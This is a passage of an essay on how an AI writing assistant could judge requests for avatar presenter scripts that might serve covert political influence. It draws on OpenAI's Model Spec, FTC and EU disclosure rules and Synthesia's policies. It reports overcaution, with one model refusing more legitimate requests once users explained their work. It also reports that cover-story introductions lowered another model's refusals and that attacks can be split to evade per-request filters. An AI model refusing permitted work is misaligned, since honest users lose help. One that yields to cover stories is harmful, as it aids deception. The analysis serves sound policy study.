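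### Five dimensions from cybersecurity

Linder and colleagues offer a more detailed way to judge content. Their cybersecurity experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests, then labelled them by technical substance and ignored the stated purpose. Whenever two requests had the same labels but seemed to deserve different answers, the experts revised the labels. They ended up with five dimensions:

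- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack that the answer would complete.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm to expect if the request did serve an attack.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise in the answer.
- **Defensive benefit** is how far the answer would help someone protect a system.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest users make such a request.

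An organisation can combine these dimensions into a policy as strict as it likes. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The dimensions can also separate requests that look alike. Two users might each ask how to make software run automatically, one when somebody logs in to Windows and the other when a Cisco network device starts up. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class, but Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, less complex and more common among honest users.

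The table below adapts the dimensions to the port script. Both the adaptation and the scores are only illustrative, because Linder and colleagues designed the framework for cybersecurity requests and tested it only on those. In the plain script, Maya describes the terminal without claiming to be anyone in particular.

| Dimension | Question for a script | Plain script | Maya says she is a lifelong resident |
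|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the deception does the text supply? | Minimal: the sponsor must still invent the neighbour | Meaningful: the text supplies the neighbour |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could a hidden sponsor do with it? | Low for one local video | Low to medium, since viewers may trust a local |
| Technical complexity | How much skill does it take to write? | Very little | Very little |
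| Defensive benefit, changed to benefit for honest users | How useful is it to an honest user? | Moderate: it explains the project to staff | Small, unless a film or role-play needs a resident |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often do honest users ask for it? | Very common | Occasional |

On these scores, a moderate policy would allow the plain script and ask for changes to the other. The adaptation is strained in places. A company video has no defensive use, so the fourth dimension had to become general usefulness. Both scripts are simple enough for a sponsor to write without AI, which also counts in favour of helping.

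The frequency score can't come from the script because it depends on what other people ask for. Linder and colleagues call their own frequency labels highly subjective and recommend using collected data. They also warn that someone can split an attack into harmless-looking requests, because the framework scores each request in isolation. If a sponsor ordered twelve plain scripts in separate conversations, each would get a low score.

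### When both users receive the same words

The main objection is that a script can be harmless in itself and still be used to deceive people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that a model writing a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or similar information. They add that giving a model enough personal information to infer the sender's intent would create security risks of its own.

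Applied to Maya, the argument's first premise is that the port company and the hidden sponsor can receive the same script, which is clearly true of the plain version. The second is that a filter that reads only the script must treat identical scripts identically. This is true by definition, so the filter has to allow both or block both. If one request in a thousand came from a hidden sponsor, allowing the script would wrongly help that one requester, and blocking it would wrongly refuse the other 999.

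The argument so far is sound, but it doesn't show that a script is never evidence of how it will be used. Deceptive requests may include a claim to be a lifelong resident more often than honest ones do, in which case the claim should raise suspicion a little. Even then, the filter would treat an honest company and a hidden sponsor alike whenever they asked for the same lifelong resident character.

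The argument also overlooks that the assistant writes the script, so it can do more than hand over a finished script or withhold it. It can choose words that are more useful to one user than to the other. Suppose Maya opens with "I'm a virtual presenter for the port company." The company can play the video as it is, while the sponsor has to edit the same words before using them, even though nobody has worked out which user is which.

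The sponsor can undo a partial answer in a few seconds by deleting a sentence, whereas a user who receives the safe answer about fireworks still has to find the electrical specifications elsewhere. Partial answers therefore protect less against a deceptive script than against dangerous instructions. They still add some work for an operator who produces scripts by the hundred, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that model training can make things harder for casual wrongdoers. They also keep the assistant from writing the lie, which has some value even if someone else adds it later.

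### Claims that are false in anyone's video

Many scripts contain wording that is itself a problem. If an avatar tells the public that she is a lifelong resident, a nurse or an independent reporter, the claim is false whichever account posts the video. The assistant doesn't need to know who the sponsor is to see the problem, provided that viewers will take her for a real person.

American consumer law uses a similar test. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Warning Letter* (2025), a business may not write, create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the speaker exists or has used the product. It also may not present an organisation it controls as an independent reviewer of its products. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The rule concerns commercial reviews and testimonials, so it may not cover a campaign for planning permission, but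 its criteria of existence, experience and independence apply well to Maya.

There is more disagreement about whether the maker of a writing tool should answer for such claims. In September 2024 the FTC brought a complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service, alleging that it generated detailed reviews with material facts unrelated to what the user had typed. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted any of the reviews. Her colleague Andrew Ferguson said that outlawing a tool because someone might use it for fraud was contrary to "precedents and common sense," according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. The advocacy group Consumer Reports replied that the tool's purpose was overwhelmingly fraud.

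Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering AI-generated reviews or testimonials. In December 2025 the FTC set the ban aside, finding that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on 22 December, the date of the warning letter to businesses. The agency was still pursuing companies that use fake testimonials but no longer held Rytr responsible for generating them.

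That settles little about how an assistant should write, since a company can have good reasons to avoid producing lies even when the law would not hold it responsible for them. The complaint did identify a fault, which is adding personal details that the user never supplied. An assistant can correct this without guessing at anyone's purpose. The first draft of the port script, for example, includes "our young people" and "our town", which the user never asked for.

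### Three versions of the port script

In the simplest version, Maya presents the terminal and the user has said nothing about her background. The assistant can keep her name, her friendly tone and the points about apprenticeships and lorries. It should change "our town" to "the town", have her introduce herself as a presenter for the port company, and ask the user to confirm the factual claims. The script loses nothing of value, and the user can restore "our town" if an employee from the harbour district turns out to be playing Maya.

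In another version, the user wants a witness:

> I've lived by this harbour all my life, and I'm a nurse. I see what lorry fumes do to children's lungs. That's why I'm backing the terminal.

The argument about fumes is legitimate, but the residence, the job and the experience on the ward all belong to someone who doesn't exist. A partial answer would keep the argument and drop the witness:

> I'm Maya, a virtual presenter for the port company. Lorry fumes can make children's asthma worse. We expect the new terminal to take lorries off the coast road, and we think families who live there will notice the difference.

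The assistant could also offer to draft interview questions for a real nurse, whose answers might be more convincing. The revised script is deliberately weaker as testimony, but it would be useless to a playwright, or to a trainer who wants staff to practise answering a worried resident. Their audiences know Maya is a character, so her claims don't deceive them. An assistant that judged only the script would weaken their work for no benefit.

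The last version makes Maya a journalist. She signs on from "Harbour Independent News" and says that her team has examined the port's plans and found that local families will gain. The assistant can keep the newsreader format, which many companies use for staff bulletins, along with any facts the user can support. The independent outlet and the investigation don't exist, so the assistant should remove both by renaming the programme "Port Company News" and changing "our team found" to "the company expects".

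These edits would have done little about Wolf News, because its logo and rented anchors would have survived any change to the words.

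## The view that the context of the request should decide

The case for judging by context is that the earlier messages, any system prompt, and any reason the user gives often reveal more about a script's use than the script does. An assistant asked to write the Wolf News script would have seen this context, but could not have seen the logo or the rented anchors.

For example, only the team's work report revealed the purpose of the data-centre comic strips. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment, notes that platforms and AI companies increasingly treat undisclosed automation, impersonation and coordinated fake activity as high-risk. All three concern how someone uses a text, so an assistant that reads only the text will usually miss them.

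Context also helps honest users. A playwright may ask for a character named Maya, a nurse who has lived by the harbour all her life. A sponsor hiding its involvement could ask for the same character, and what the playwright has told the assistant about the play may be the only thing that distinguishes the two requests.

This view is hard to apply because an assistant sees little context and can verify even less. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what will happen to the output. OpenAI treats this as a reason to write explicit policies, which settle many judgement calls in advance and make answers to similar prompts more consistent.

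### What OpenAI tells its models to presume

OpenAI (2025) publishes those policies in the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. The rules described here come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The December 18, 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users, and the August 18, 2026 update covered teenagers again, false premises in users' questions and the limits of the assistant's abilities. Neither entry mentions presumed intent, clarifying questions or political manipulation, but both mention minor edits, so the wording of these rules may have changed slightly.

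The assistant should start by assuming good faith when a request is ambiguous and at least one reasonable reading is acceptable, and it should not judge the user. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should therefore get a list, but someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting should not. OpenAI recognises that a thief could use the shopkeeper's list. It calls this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and relies on its usage policies, under which it can act against the user's account.

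The presumption ends when the user reveals an illicit aim. OpenAI illustrates this with two questions about a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. If the user only asks for its volume, the assistant should calculate it. If the user asks for help building the bomb and says they need the volume to buy enough explosives, the assistant should refuse, although the calculation is the same. OpenAI reasons that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Anyone who judged by content alone would find this odd, since the refusal keeps no information from the user, who can find the formula in any school textbook.

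OpenAI advises that an assistant deciding whether to ask a clarifying question should weigh the harm a wrong guess would do against the nuisance of being asked. It should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help. If a user wants a Valentine's card for her husband, however, the assistant should ask a question first, because a generic card is no use to her. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester.

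However, the assistant must never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. One of OpenAI's examples of a bad answer to the question about volume is to ask whether the user intends "to actually build the bomb". The rule makes sense because asking accuses honest users and doesn't stop dishonest ones, who will say no.

Under the rule, the assistant can still ask a useful question about Maya, such as "Whose name should appear on screen?" A scriptwriter would ask any client this, and the answer improves the script whoever the client is. Asking "Is this for an influence operation?" would break the rule.

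### The rule on political manipulation

OpenAI has a separate rule for politics that neither developers nor users can override. The assistant must not produce content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group, but it may write political content for a broad audience, on any subject and for any side. For example, it may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a series of posts that exploits the economic anxieties of 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain.

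OpenAI applies the rule even to people who ask to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says which candidate he is leaning towards and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give him general arguments for the other candidate, but none tailored to fathers of daughters. Otherwise, OpenAI explains, anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Most people who sent that message would probably be telling the truth, but OpenAI disregards what they say about themselves.

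The rule is a poor fit for covert influence because it depends on whom a message targets, not on whether the message hides who is behind it. If the assistant treats the port terminal as a political question, a video aimed at young fathers in the harbour district could break the rule even though it carries the port company's logo. A video in which an invented neighbour addresses the general public might not break it.

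Other parts of the Model Spec are more relevant. OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. By default, the assistant should also not mislead third parties, but a user or developer can override this with an explicit instruction. OpenAI again relies mainly on its usage policies to address deception that happens after the assistant has written the text. Those policies also prohibit political campaigning and mass political messaging.

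People who can consult the policy also find political requests hard to classify. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examined ten prompts about political activities that other researchers had used as examples of harmful requests. Complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were fine. One borderline prompt asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents during a political campaign, which is close to a request for a presenter script.

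Models have also followed this rule less well than other rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI models to judge how well 16 models followed their makers' published rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about OpenAI's current models.

### How far one signal should move the assistant

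An assistant that reads context still has to decide how much a suspicious detail should count. Bayes' rule gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which here compare the number of covert requests with the number of legitimate ones:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds before the signal come from the base rate, the share of all similar requests that serve covert influence. Suppose, for illustration, that the base rate is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. If the user's message contains a signal that is 100 times more common in covert requests than in legitimate ones, the odds become 100 to 999, and the probability of covert use is 100 ÷ 1,099, or about 9%.

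Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are covert, and a signal appears in half of them. If the signal is 100 times as common in covert requests as in legitimate ones, it also appears in 0.5% of the 99,900 legitimate requests, or about 500. A request that shows the signal then has about a 9% chance of being covert, which is lower than most people expect. An assistant that refused every such request would turn away about ten honest users for each covert one, and it would still help the 50 covert users who didn't show the signal.

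A ratio of 100 is also generous. Two signals from the earlier table, an invented local resident and a political subject, are each probably much weaker evidence. The base rate matters just as much. With a ratio of 100, the probability would be about 50% at a base rate of 1 in 100 and about 1% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Nobody outside the AI companies can measure the true base rate for presenter scripts.

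The calculation supports OpenAI's presumption of good faith for ordinary requests. A 9% chance may still matter, though, because the right response also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Several weak signals can add up to strong evidence, but multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent. If they are, three signals with a ratio of 10 each give a combined ratio of 1,000, which would raise a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to a probability of about 50%.

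That is correct only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that an honest user who shows one signal is no more likely than other honest users to show another, and the same is true of covert users. This is often untrue of requests for presenter scripts. The consultant preparing for a public meeting, for example, shows several signals because of one decision to rehearse, so multiplying the signals' ratios would count much the same evidence several times.

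The correct method counts only what each signal adds once the earlier ones are known. Suppose the first signal is 10 times as common in covert requests as in legitimate ones. Among requests that already show it, the second might be only twice as common in covert requests, and the third only one and a half times as common. The combined ratio is then 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30, and the probability that the request is covert is about 3% instead of 50%.

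Related signals can also be stronger together than multiplying their separate strengths would suggest. A company might leave its name out of a script because a product is still secret, and a trainer might want twenty residents for a role-play. But neither explanation covers a request with both features, because secrecy doesn't explain the residents and a role-play is no reason to hide the company. An assistant therefore has to look for one ordinary project that would explain the whole request, which is harder than scoring each signal separately.

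### The port script, one fact at a time

The table below applies this method to the port script, using invented ratios. Each ratio shows how much a new fact should count once the assistant knows the facts in the rows above.

| New fact | Likelihood ratio | Chance of covert use | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for Maya's script | None yet | 0.1% | Write it |
| The system prompt describes an HR training platform | 0.1 | 0.01% | Write it for new staff |
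| The user wants the sponsor left out | 20 | 0.2% | Write it and ask one question |
| The user wants twenty "residents" with different biographies | 50 | 9% | Offer a disclosed version |
| The user says the residents will post as real people | No calculation needed | Very high | Decline |

Covert use is less likely on the training platform because someone running a covert campaign has less reason to be there. It is still possible, since the Wolf News anchors also came from a business-video service.

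The request to leave out the sponsor is less troubling than it sounds, because new staff know who employs them and the company's logo may be on screen throughout. The assistant can write the script and ask whether the company's name will appear in the video or whether Maya should say it. If nobody replies, which is likely when software sends the requests, the assistant can leave the name out as instructed and avoid having Maya claim to live in the town.

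The twenty residents make the training explanation less convincing, but it could still be true. A port company might well want its staff to practise talking to the neighbours. For that purpose, some of the residents should be angry about noise or house prices, because staff learn little from rehearsing with people who agree with them. If all twenty support the terminal, the request fits a campaign better than staff training.

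A good response at this stage is to offer twenty character cards, each marked as a fictional resident for training, with some opponents among them and notes for the trainer. An honest trainer loses almost nothing and may get a better exercise. A hidden sponsor would have to redo much of the work, because the cards are labelled and several of the characters argue against the terminal. With a 9% chance that the requester is a hidden sponsor, declining would turn away about ten trainers for every sponsor.

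If the user adds that the residents will post from separate accounts and that nobody must connect them with the port, the assistant no longer has to infer the deception, because the user has described it. The assistant should decline to write the residents' posts, say why in a sentence, and offer to help the company make its case under its own name or collect statements from real supporters. If the user then deletes the remark about accounts and asks again, the assistant should still consider it.

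### What "this is for HR training" is worth

Suppose the training platform's system prompt were missing and the user had typed "this is for HR training" instead. Anyone can type those words, so their value as evidence depends on how often honest and covert users each do so. If 40% of honest users and 20% of covert users mentioned such a purpose, the claim would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and would lower the probability that the user is covert from 9% to about 5%. Once covert users learned that the phrase worked, they would use it as often as honest users, which would raise the ratio to 1 and make the claim useless as evidence.

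A user's admission that they want to hide a sponsor is much better evidence than an excuse. Honest users gain nothing by falsely admitting this, so the assistant should generally believe anyone who does. The Kenyan user's demand for tweets that looked spontaneous was valuable evidence for this reason. Operators can learn to keep quiet, but their silence doesn't make the next user's excuse more credible.

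A system prompt usually deserves more trust than a remark from the end user, who often can't edit it. But OpenAI points out that when a developer reaches a model through its API, the assistant can't know whether there is a separate end user. The operators linked to the MEK wrote their own standing instructions for the agent they shared. In such cases, the system prompt is only another claim by the person making the request.

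An assistant can also make good use of an unverifiable claim by treating it as a brief. If the script is for HR training, it should sound like HR training:

> Welcome to your first day at the port. I'm Maya, your guide this morning. Visitors will ask you what the new terminal means for families in the town, so here is what the company expects.

If the assistant believes the stated purpose and writes for that audience, a real HR manager gets a better script than the original, while someone who lied gets one that would look absurd on a fake resident's account. The assistant doesn't have to work out which of them it is talking to or question anyone's honesty.

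The rest of the conversation can also cast doubt on a user's claim about what a script is for. Hashtags and a search-optimised description, which the Stop News operators requested along with their scripts, have little use in a video for new staff. One such mismatch might only mean that the marketing department is sharing the job, but several would justify returning to the question of whose name will appear on screen.

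### How stated purposes changed answers in a cybersecurity test

The most detailed recent evidence on whether current models handle stated purposes sensibly comes from cybersecurity. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses 430 tasks built around known software flaws and security puzzles. Each task has three requests, in which the model must find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write an exploit that uses it for an attack. Security experts scored every proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to a working attack. The main analysis treats explanations as safe, along with proofs of concept scored 1 or 2, and treats everything else as risky.

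Saebo and colleagues tested the effect of context by putting four different introductions before the same requests. The introductions presented the user as a student with a lab assignment, a security engineer checking a reported flaw, a tester with a client's written authorisation, or a researcher running a benchmark. The team tested five models this way on a subset of 50 tasks, which comprised 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones.

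Three of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed little. Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful. It complied with 39 of the safe requests (53.4%) without an introduction, and with between 27 and 37 (37.0% to 50.7%) with one, depending on the introduction. It refused every risky request, with or without an introduction.

GPT-5.6 Terra became less cautious when requests came with an introduction. It refused 54.5% of the risky requests (42) without an introduction and between 20.8% and 50.6% (16 to 39) with one.

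These results are a problem for the view that context should decide. An honest engineer who explained her job to Opus 5.5 was less likely to get help than one who said nothing, while an attacker with a cover story was more likely to get help from GPT-5.6 Terra than one without. The three steady models don't deserve much credit for ignoring claims they couldn't check. In the main test, GPT-6.1 Sol refused every proof of concept and every exploit, and DeepSeek refused only five of 1,290 requests, so there was little room for an introduction to make a difference with either. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, when it should have refused the higher-risk ones more often.

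The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about the models' judgement. Each model answered each request only once, so differences of a few requests could be due to chance. In the main test, 99.5% of refusals by the closed models came from the companies' content filters or from an automatic switch to another model. The introductions may therefore have affected the filters more than the models' reasoning. All four introductions described legitimate work, so the test can't show how the models would have responded if the user had admitted to an illegitimate purpose.

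A smaller experiment tested the effect of earlier messages. GPT-5.6 Terra did the same 50 tasks twice, once with a fresh start for each request and once with its previous work still in the conversation. Total refusals barely changed, from 44 with fresh starts to 41 with the earlier work included. However, with the earlier work included, the model itself declined six times instead of once, while the filter stopped fewer requests. The numbers are far too small to support a firm conclusion, but they are a reason to test the model and the filter separately.

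These were all cyber tasks, so the results may not carry over to scripts. Saebo and colleagues could ask experts how much closer a piece of code brings an attacker to an attack. The plain port script contains no comparable danger, so the decision would have to depend far more on the stated purpose.

### The nearest tests on persuasion

Most research on political personas has not examined the context of the request. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) gave political personas to models running on local machines and measured how well they stayed in character and kept to an ideology during a debate, but it did not test whether the models were more willing to help when the user gave an innocent reason.

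*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) is a little more relevant because it changed the model's instructions. Models with a neutral persona generally gave limited endorsement to social media posts and news content that used persuasion techniques, but a partisan persona made their endorsements much more polarised, especially for the persuasive messages. A system prompt can therefore affect how a model judges political material, as well as give it information about the user. An assistant instructed to act as a proud supporter of the port might be worse at judging whether Maya's script is misleading, although the experiment measured endorsement rather than scriptwriting.

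## The view that the speaker should be verified and disclosed

An assistant reading a script and its context has to guess at facts that somebody could check, such as who the customer is and whether the person on screen agreed to appear. Video vendors and legislators have often set conditions on the speaker instead of judging the script. These conditions require the vendor to identify its customer, the person whose face is used to consent, and the audience to be told who is speaking and on whose behalf.

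These conditions suit the port case because they directly address the neighbours' mistake. An honest port company loses very little by giving its name, whereas a hidden sponsor loses the concealment it was paying for. Nobody has to judge the sponsor's motives or decide whether the terminal is good for local families.

Synthesia had also found that checking facts wasn't enough. It used to allow stock avatars in news-like videos as long as the content was factual, according to Ampere News' *Crooks are hijacking AI avatars to use for cybercrime*. Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs and policy, told the outlet that it hadn't accounted for people using factual content to polarise communities or a country.

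### Synthesia's rules by topic, account and avatar

By July 2024 the company had restricted news content to news organisations with an enterprise subscription, as GZERO Media (2024) reported, and that October it restricted political content too. What customers can make now depends on the topic, their plan and the type of avatar. An Enterprise plan includes an identity check. Personal and Studio avatars copy a real person, while a Synthetic avatar has a face designed with AI.

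The table below combines two of the company's current help pages, Diaz-Gomes's *Political Content* and *Media Reporting (News)*, also by Diaz-Gomes.

| What the video does | Plan | Avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Gives staff company news | None specified | Any, including stock |
| Explains political history or theory neutrally | None specified | Any, including stock |
| Presents obviously fictional or satirical news | None specified | Personal, Studio or Synthetic |
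| Reports current events to the public | Enterprise | Personal, Studio or Synthetic |
| Backs a party, or gives an opinion on a proposed law or policy | Enterprise | Personal, Studio or Synthetic |
| Spreads conspiracy theories or encourages people to undermine elections | Not allowed | None |

Company news has the lightest restrictions partly because staff already know who is addressing them. Farley explains in *Why can't I use stock avatars for my content?* that the limits on stock avatars prevent audiences from misunderstanding whom an avatar represents. That risk is much smaller in a video about new hires than in a public news bulletin, as the Wolf News anchors showed. The limits also protect the actors, who may lose work if they seem to support a coup but are unlikely to be harmed by announcing a change to the holiday policy.

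The exception covers only company news. Synthesia's *Content Moderation FAQs* page says that using a video internally doesn't change the moderation decision, so a staff video about how to vote would still count as political. Adding a disclaimer doesn't allow a customer to use a stock avatar for restricted content either. A disclaimer does little for the actor, though the rule seems harsh on a customer who is being open with viewers.

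These rules still require Synthesia to judge what counts as politics or news. According to Diaz-Gomes in *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process*, automated systems check every video and send some to human reviewers, who consider each video's purpose and context as well as the avatar. Paying customers can appeal.

### The port script under these rules

Maya can probably be a stock avatar for the first morning at the port, but her script needs editing. She ends by calling the terminal a good change "for our town", and Synthesia's *Platform Integrity* page bars stock avatars from voicing opinions or personal experiences as their own. She could instead say, "The company expects the terminal to bring apprenticeships." Even then, the rules are not fully consistent. Farley states that a stock avatar can't represent a particular organisation, but Diaz-Gomes lists "Welcome to our quarterly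 company update" as an acceptable line for one.

Suppose the port company wants to show the video to the public while the terminal is awaiting approval. A building project may not count as a "proposed policy", but one of Diaz-Gomes's examples of political content is a business warning that tariffs will hurt its profits and telling viewers how to vote. Asking residents to support a planning application is similar, so the company would be wise to use an Enterprise plan and a custom avatar. If the terminal already has approval and the video is an ordinary advertisement, the political rule doesn't apply. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* would still require the company to get Synthesia's written consent to use a stock avatar in paid social media advertising.

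The lifelong resident is a harder case. A stock avatar can't play her, because she has opinions and experiences and speaks for a community. A real resident could agree to a Personal avatar. For Synthetic avatars, Synthesia's *Synthetic Avatars* guide only advises users to "avoid presenting the avatar as a real person". The acceptable use policy bans customers from misrepresenting their affiliation in ways likely to mislead, but only in content from non-enterprise plans. Customers allowed to make political videos are on enterprise plans, so the clearest ban on posing as a local resident doesn't apply to them, though broader bans on disinformation campaigns and false source information do.

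Synthesia has one advantage over a text assistant, which is that it knows which type of avatar will speak. When a Synthetic avatar claims to have lived by the harbour all her life, a reviewer can be sure the claim is false and only has to judge whether viewers will realise it. An assistant that receives the same line can't rule out that a real Maya will read it.

The policy should allow the consultant to create a dozen residents to rehearse against, since it exempts clearly labelled role-play that a reasonable viewer would understand. "Harbour Independent News" would need an Enterprise plan and a custom avatar, and should still be refused because its investigation never happened and the rules forbid fabricated details. A sponsor who wants twelve neighbours could easily use the Synthetic avatars, which Synthesia recommends for making a diverse set of presenters to suit different audiences.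 Such a set is as useful for inventing neighbours as it is for a retailer with shops in several countries.

### Whether the accountability argument survives

Voica (2024), in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*, defended the October 2024 rule by arguing that the identity check on enterprise accounts would deter anonymous users. The rule also required the avatar to copy the voice and likeness of an enterprise user who had consented, which Voica argued would make the speech more transparent by "clearly identifying the organization or individual behind the message".

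Using real people as speakers provides some accountability. They can refuse to take part, they may meet their neighbours the next day, and a sponsor who wants twelve residents has to find twelve willing people. But the claim about identification is too strong, because viewers who don't recognise an employee of the port company can't tell from her face where she works.

The second ground has since mostly ceased to hold. In January 2026, Diaz-Gomes's *Disagreeable Content* page still limited political videos to Studio and Personal avatars. On 1 April, *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0* (Voica, 2026) described custom avatars as including AI-generated likenesses that users design themselves. The current political page also accepts Synthetic avatars, so an Enterprise customer can now use a presenter who isn't a real person to deliver its political opinions.

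A narrower version of the argument still holds. Synthesia knows which organisation ordered the video, can close its account and can answer an investigator's questions. Viewers benefit from that knowledge only if someone shares it with them, and the political page doesn't require the video to name its sponsor. After the Burkina Faso videos, Synthesia banned the account but didn't disclose who owned it.

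There are still decent reasons to allow designed faces. Nobody ends up in Dan Dewhirst's position, and people who would be in danger if they appeared on screen can make a video. But the video then needs a line naming the organisation, because the presenter is not a real person who can answer for the words.

### Consent to a face is not consent to a script

When an avatar copies a real person, Synthesia requires that person's informed consent. Diaz-Gomes adds in *Avatar Policy Foundation* that the person can review how colleagues use the avatar, withdraw permission and have it deleted. Deleting the avatar doesn't remove existing videos. If an employee shares her avatar and then leaves the company, her former colleagues can keep making new videos with it until she removes their access.

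An employee of the port company might therefore agree in March to present safety videos, then discover in September, after moving to a new job, that the company is using her likeness to argue for the terminal. Dewhirst was in much the same position. Diaz-Gomes advises companies to appoint someone to approve videos before release, but that person need not be the one whose face appears in them.

For a neutral script about hard hats, general consent from the person shown is probably enough. For an opinion, that person should approve the actual words, as a minister does with a ghostwritten speech. An assistant can't obtain the approval itself, but when a user asks for an opinion piece in the voice of a colleague named Maya, it can head the draft "for Maya's approval" and avoid inventing experiences for her.

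### Disclosure duties now in force

Several laws now require advertisers or publishers to tell viewers something about a video like Maya's, but what they must disclose varies by law.

New York's law on synthetic performers took effect on 9 June 2026. *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (Croke Fairchild, 2026) describes it as the first American state law on digitally created human performers in commercial advertising. A business that advertises its property or services must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer, whether or not the advertisement is misleading. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* adds that the duty applies only if the advertiser actually knows about the performer. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

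The definition in the bill published by the New York State Senate (2025) covers digital assets that are made with generative AI or other software and give the impression of a performance. According to the National Law Review, the apparent human must also be "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A designed Maya meets this condition, but a stock avatar copied from a working actor may not, since people can recognise the actor, as someone recognised Dewhirst. A campaign for planning permission may also fall outside the law, because it doesn't obviously advertise a property or service.

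In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides duties between providers, which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. Synthesia is a provider, and the port company would be a deployer.

Providers must put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the Act's dates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. That grace period has ended, and it never applied to deployers, who have had to label deep fakes since August 2026.

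The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend this to people who could plausibly exist, including realistic AI avatars, so the definition could cover Maya even though she doesn't exist. Content can be a deep fake even if the deployer didn't mean to deceive anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results, so an internal video can need a label too. Content may fall outside the definition if its audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

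Viewers must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

People who use AI in a purely personal capacity have no duty under the Act. Neither does a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency without controlling how the agency uses AI. In that case, Article 50 requires the agency to label the advertisement. If a human actor reads an AI-written port script on camera, there is probably no deep fake to label, since the person on screen is real.

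Under a separate rule for published text, deployers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. When that exception applies, the European Commission wants the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible to be easy to find. In a written version of Maya's case, readers might then see the name of whoever is responsible instead of an AI label, although the editor and the paying sponsor can be different people.

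American federal rules depend less on how someone made the video. A testimonial can break the FTC's ban on fake testimonials whether the supposed customer is a human actor or an avatar. The agency's Endorsement Guides also call for disclosure when an endorser has a connection to the seller, such as payment, that viewers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Both sets of rules deal with commerce, so they fit a dispute over a harbour only loosely.

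### An AI label and a sponsor's name

Suppose the hidden sponsor obeys the rules on AI labels and puts "AI-generated" in the corner of all twelve neighbours' videos. Viewers now know that software produced the faces, but not that one organisation paid for everything. They may still think that a dozen real households wrote the messages and used avatars because they were shy.

RollWorks' *New York*, an advertising company's guide to the state law, suggests labels such as "Ad Contains Synthetic Performer". These labels don't identify the advertiser. That hardly matters in an ordinary advertisement, which usually shows the product and its maker, but in Maya's case the advertiser's identity is missing.

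A sponsor's name has the opposite strength. If all twelve videos carry the words "Paid for by the port company", viewers can tell whom the speakers represent and that the twelve voices have one source. They may still mistake an avatar for a real resident who has accepted a fee. A video for the public therefore needs both facts, and one short sentence can hold them:

> I'm Maya, an AI presenter, and the port company paid for this video.

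A speaker can justifiably make one of the two disclosures without the other. El Pana and La Chama disclosed that they were artificial but not who their reporters were. A company spokesperson filmed in the ordinary way needs no AI label but should still name her employer. Other laws contain most of the rules on sponsors. For instance, the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising requires advertisements to identify who paid for them, whether or not they were made with AI.

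### Verified firms with hidden clients
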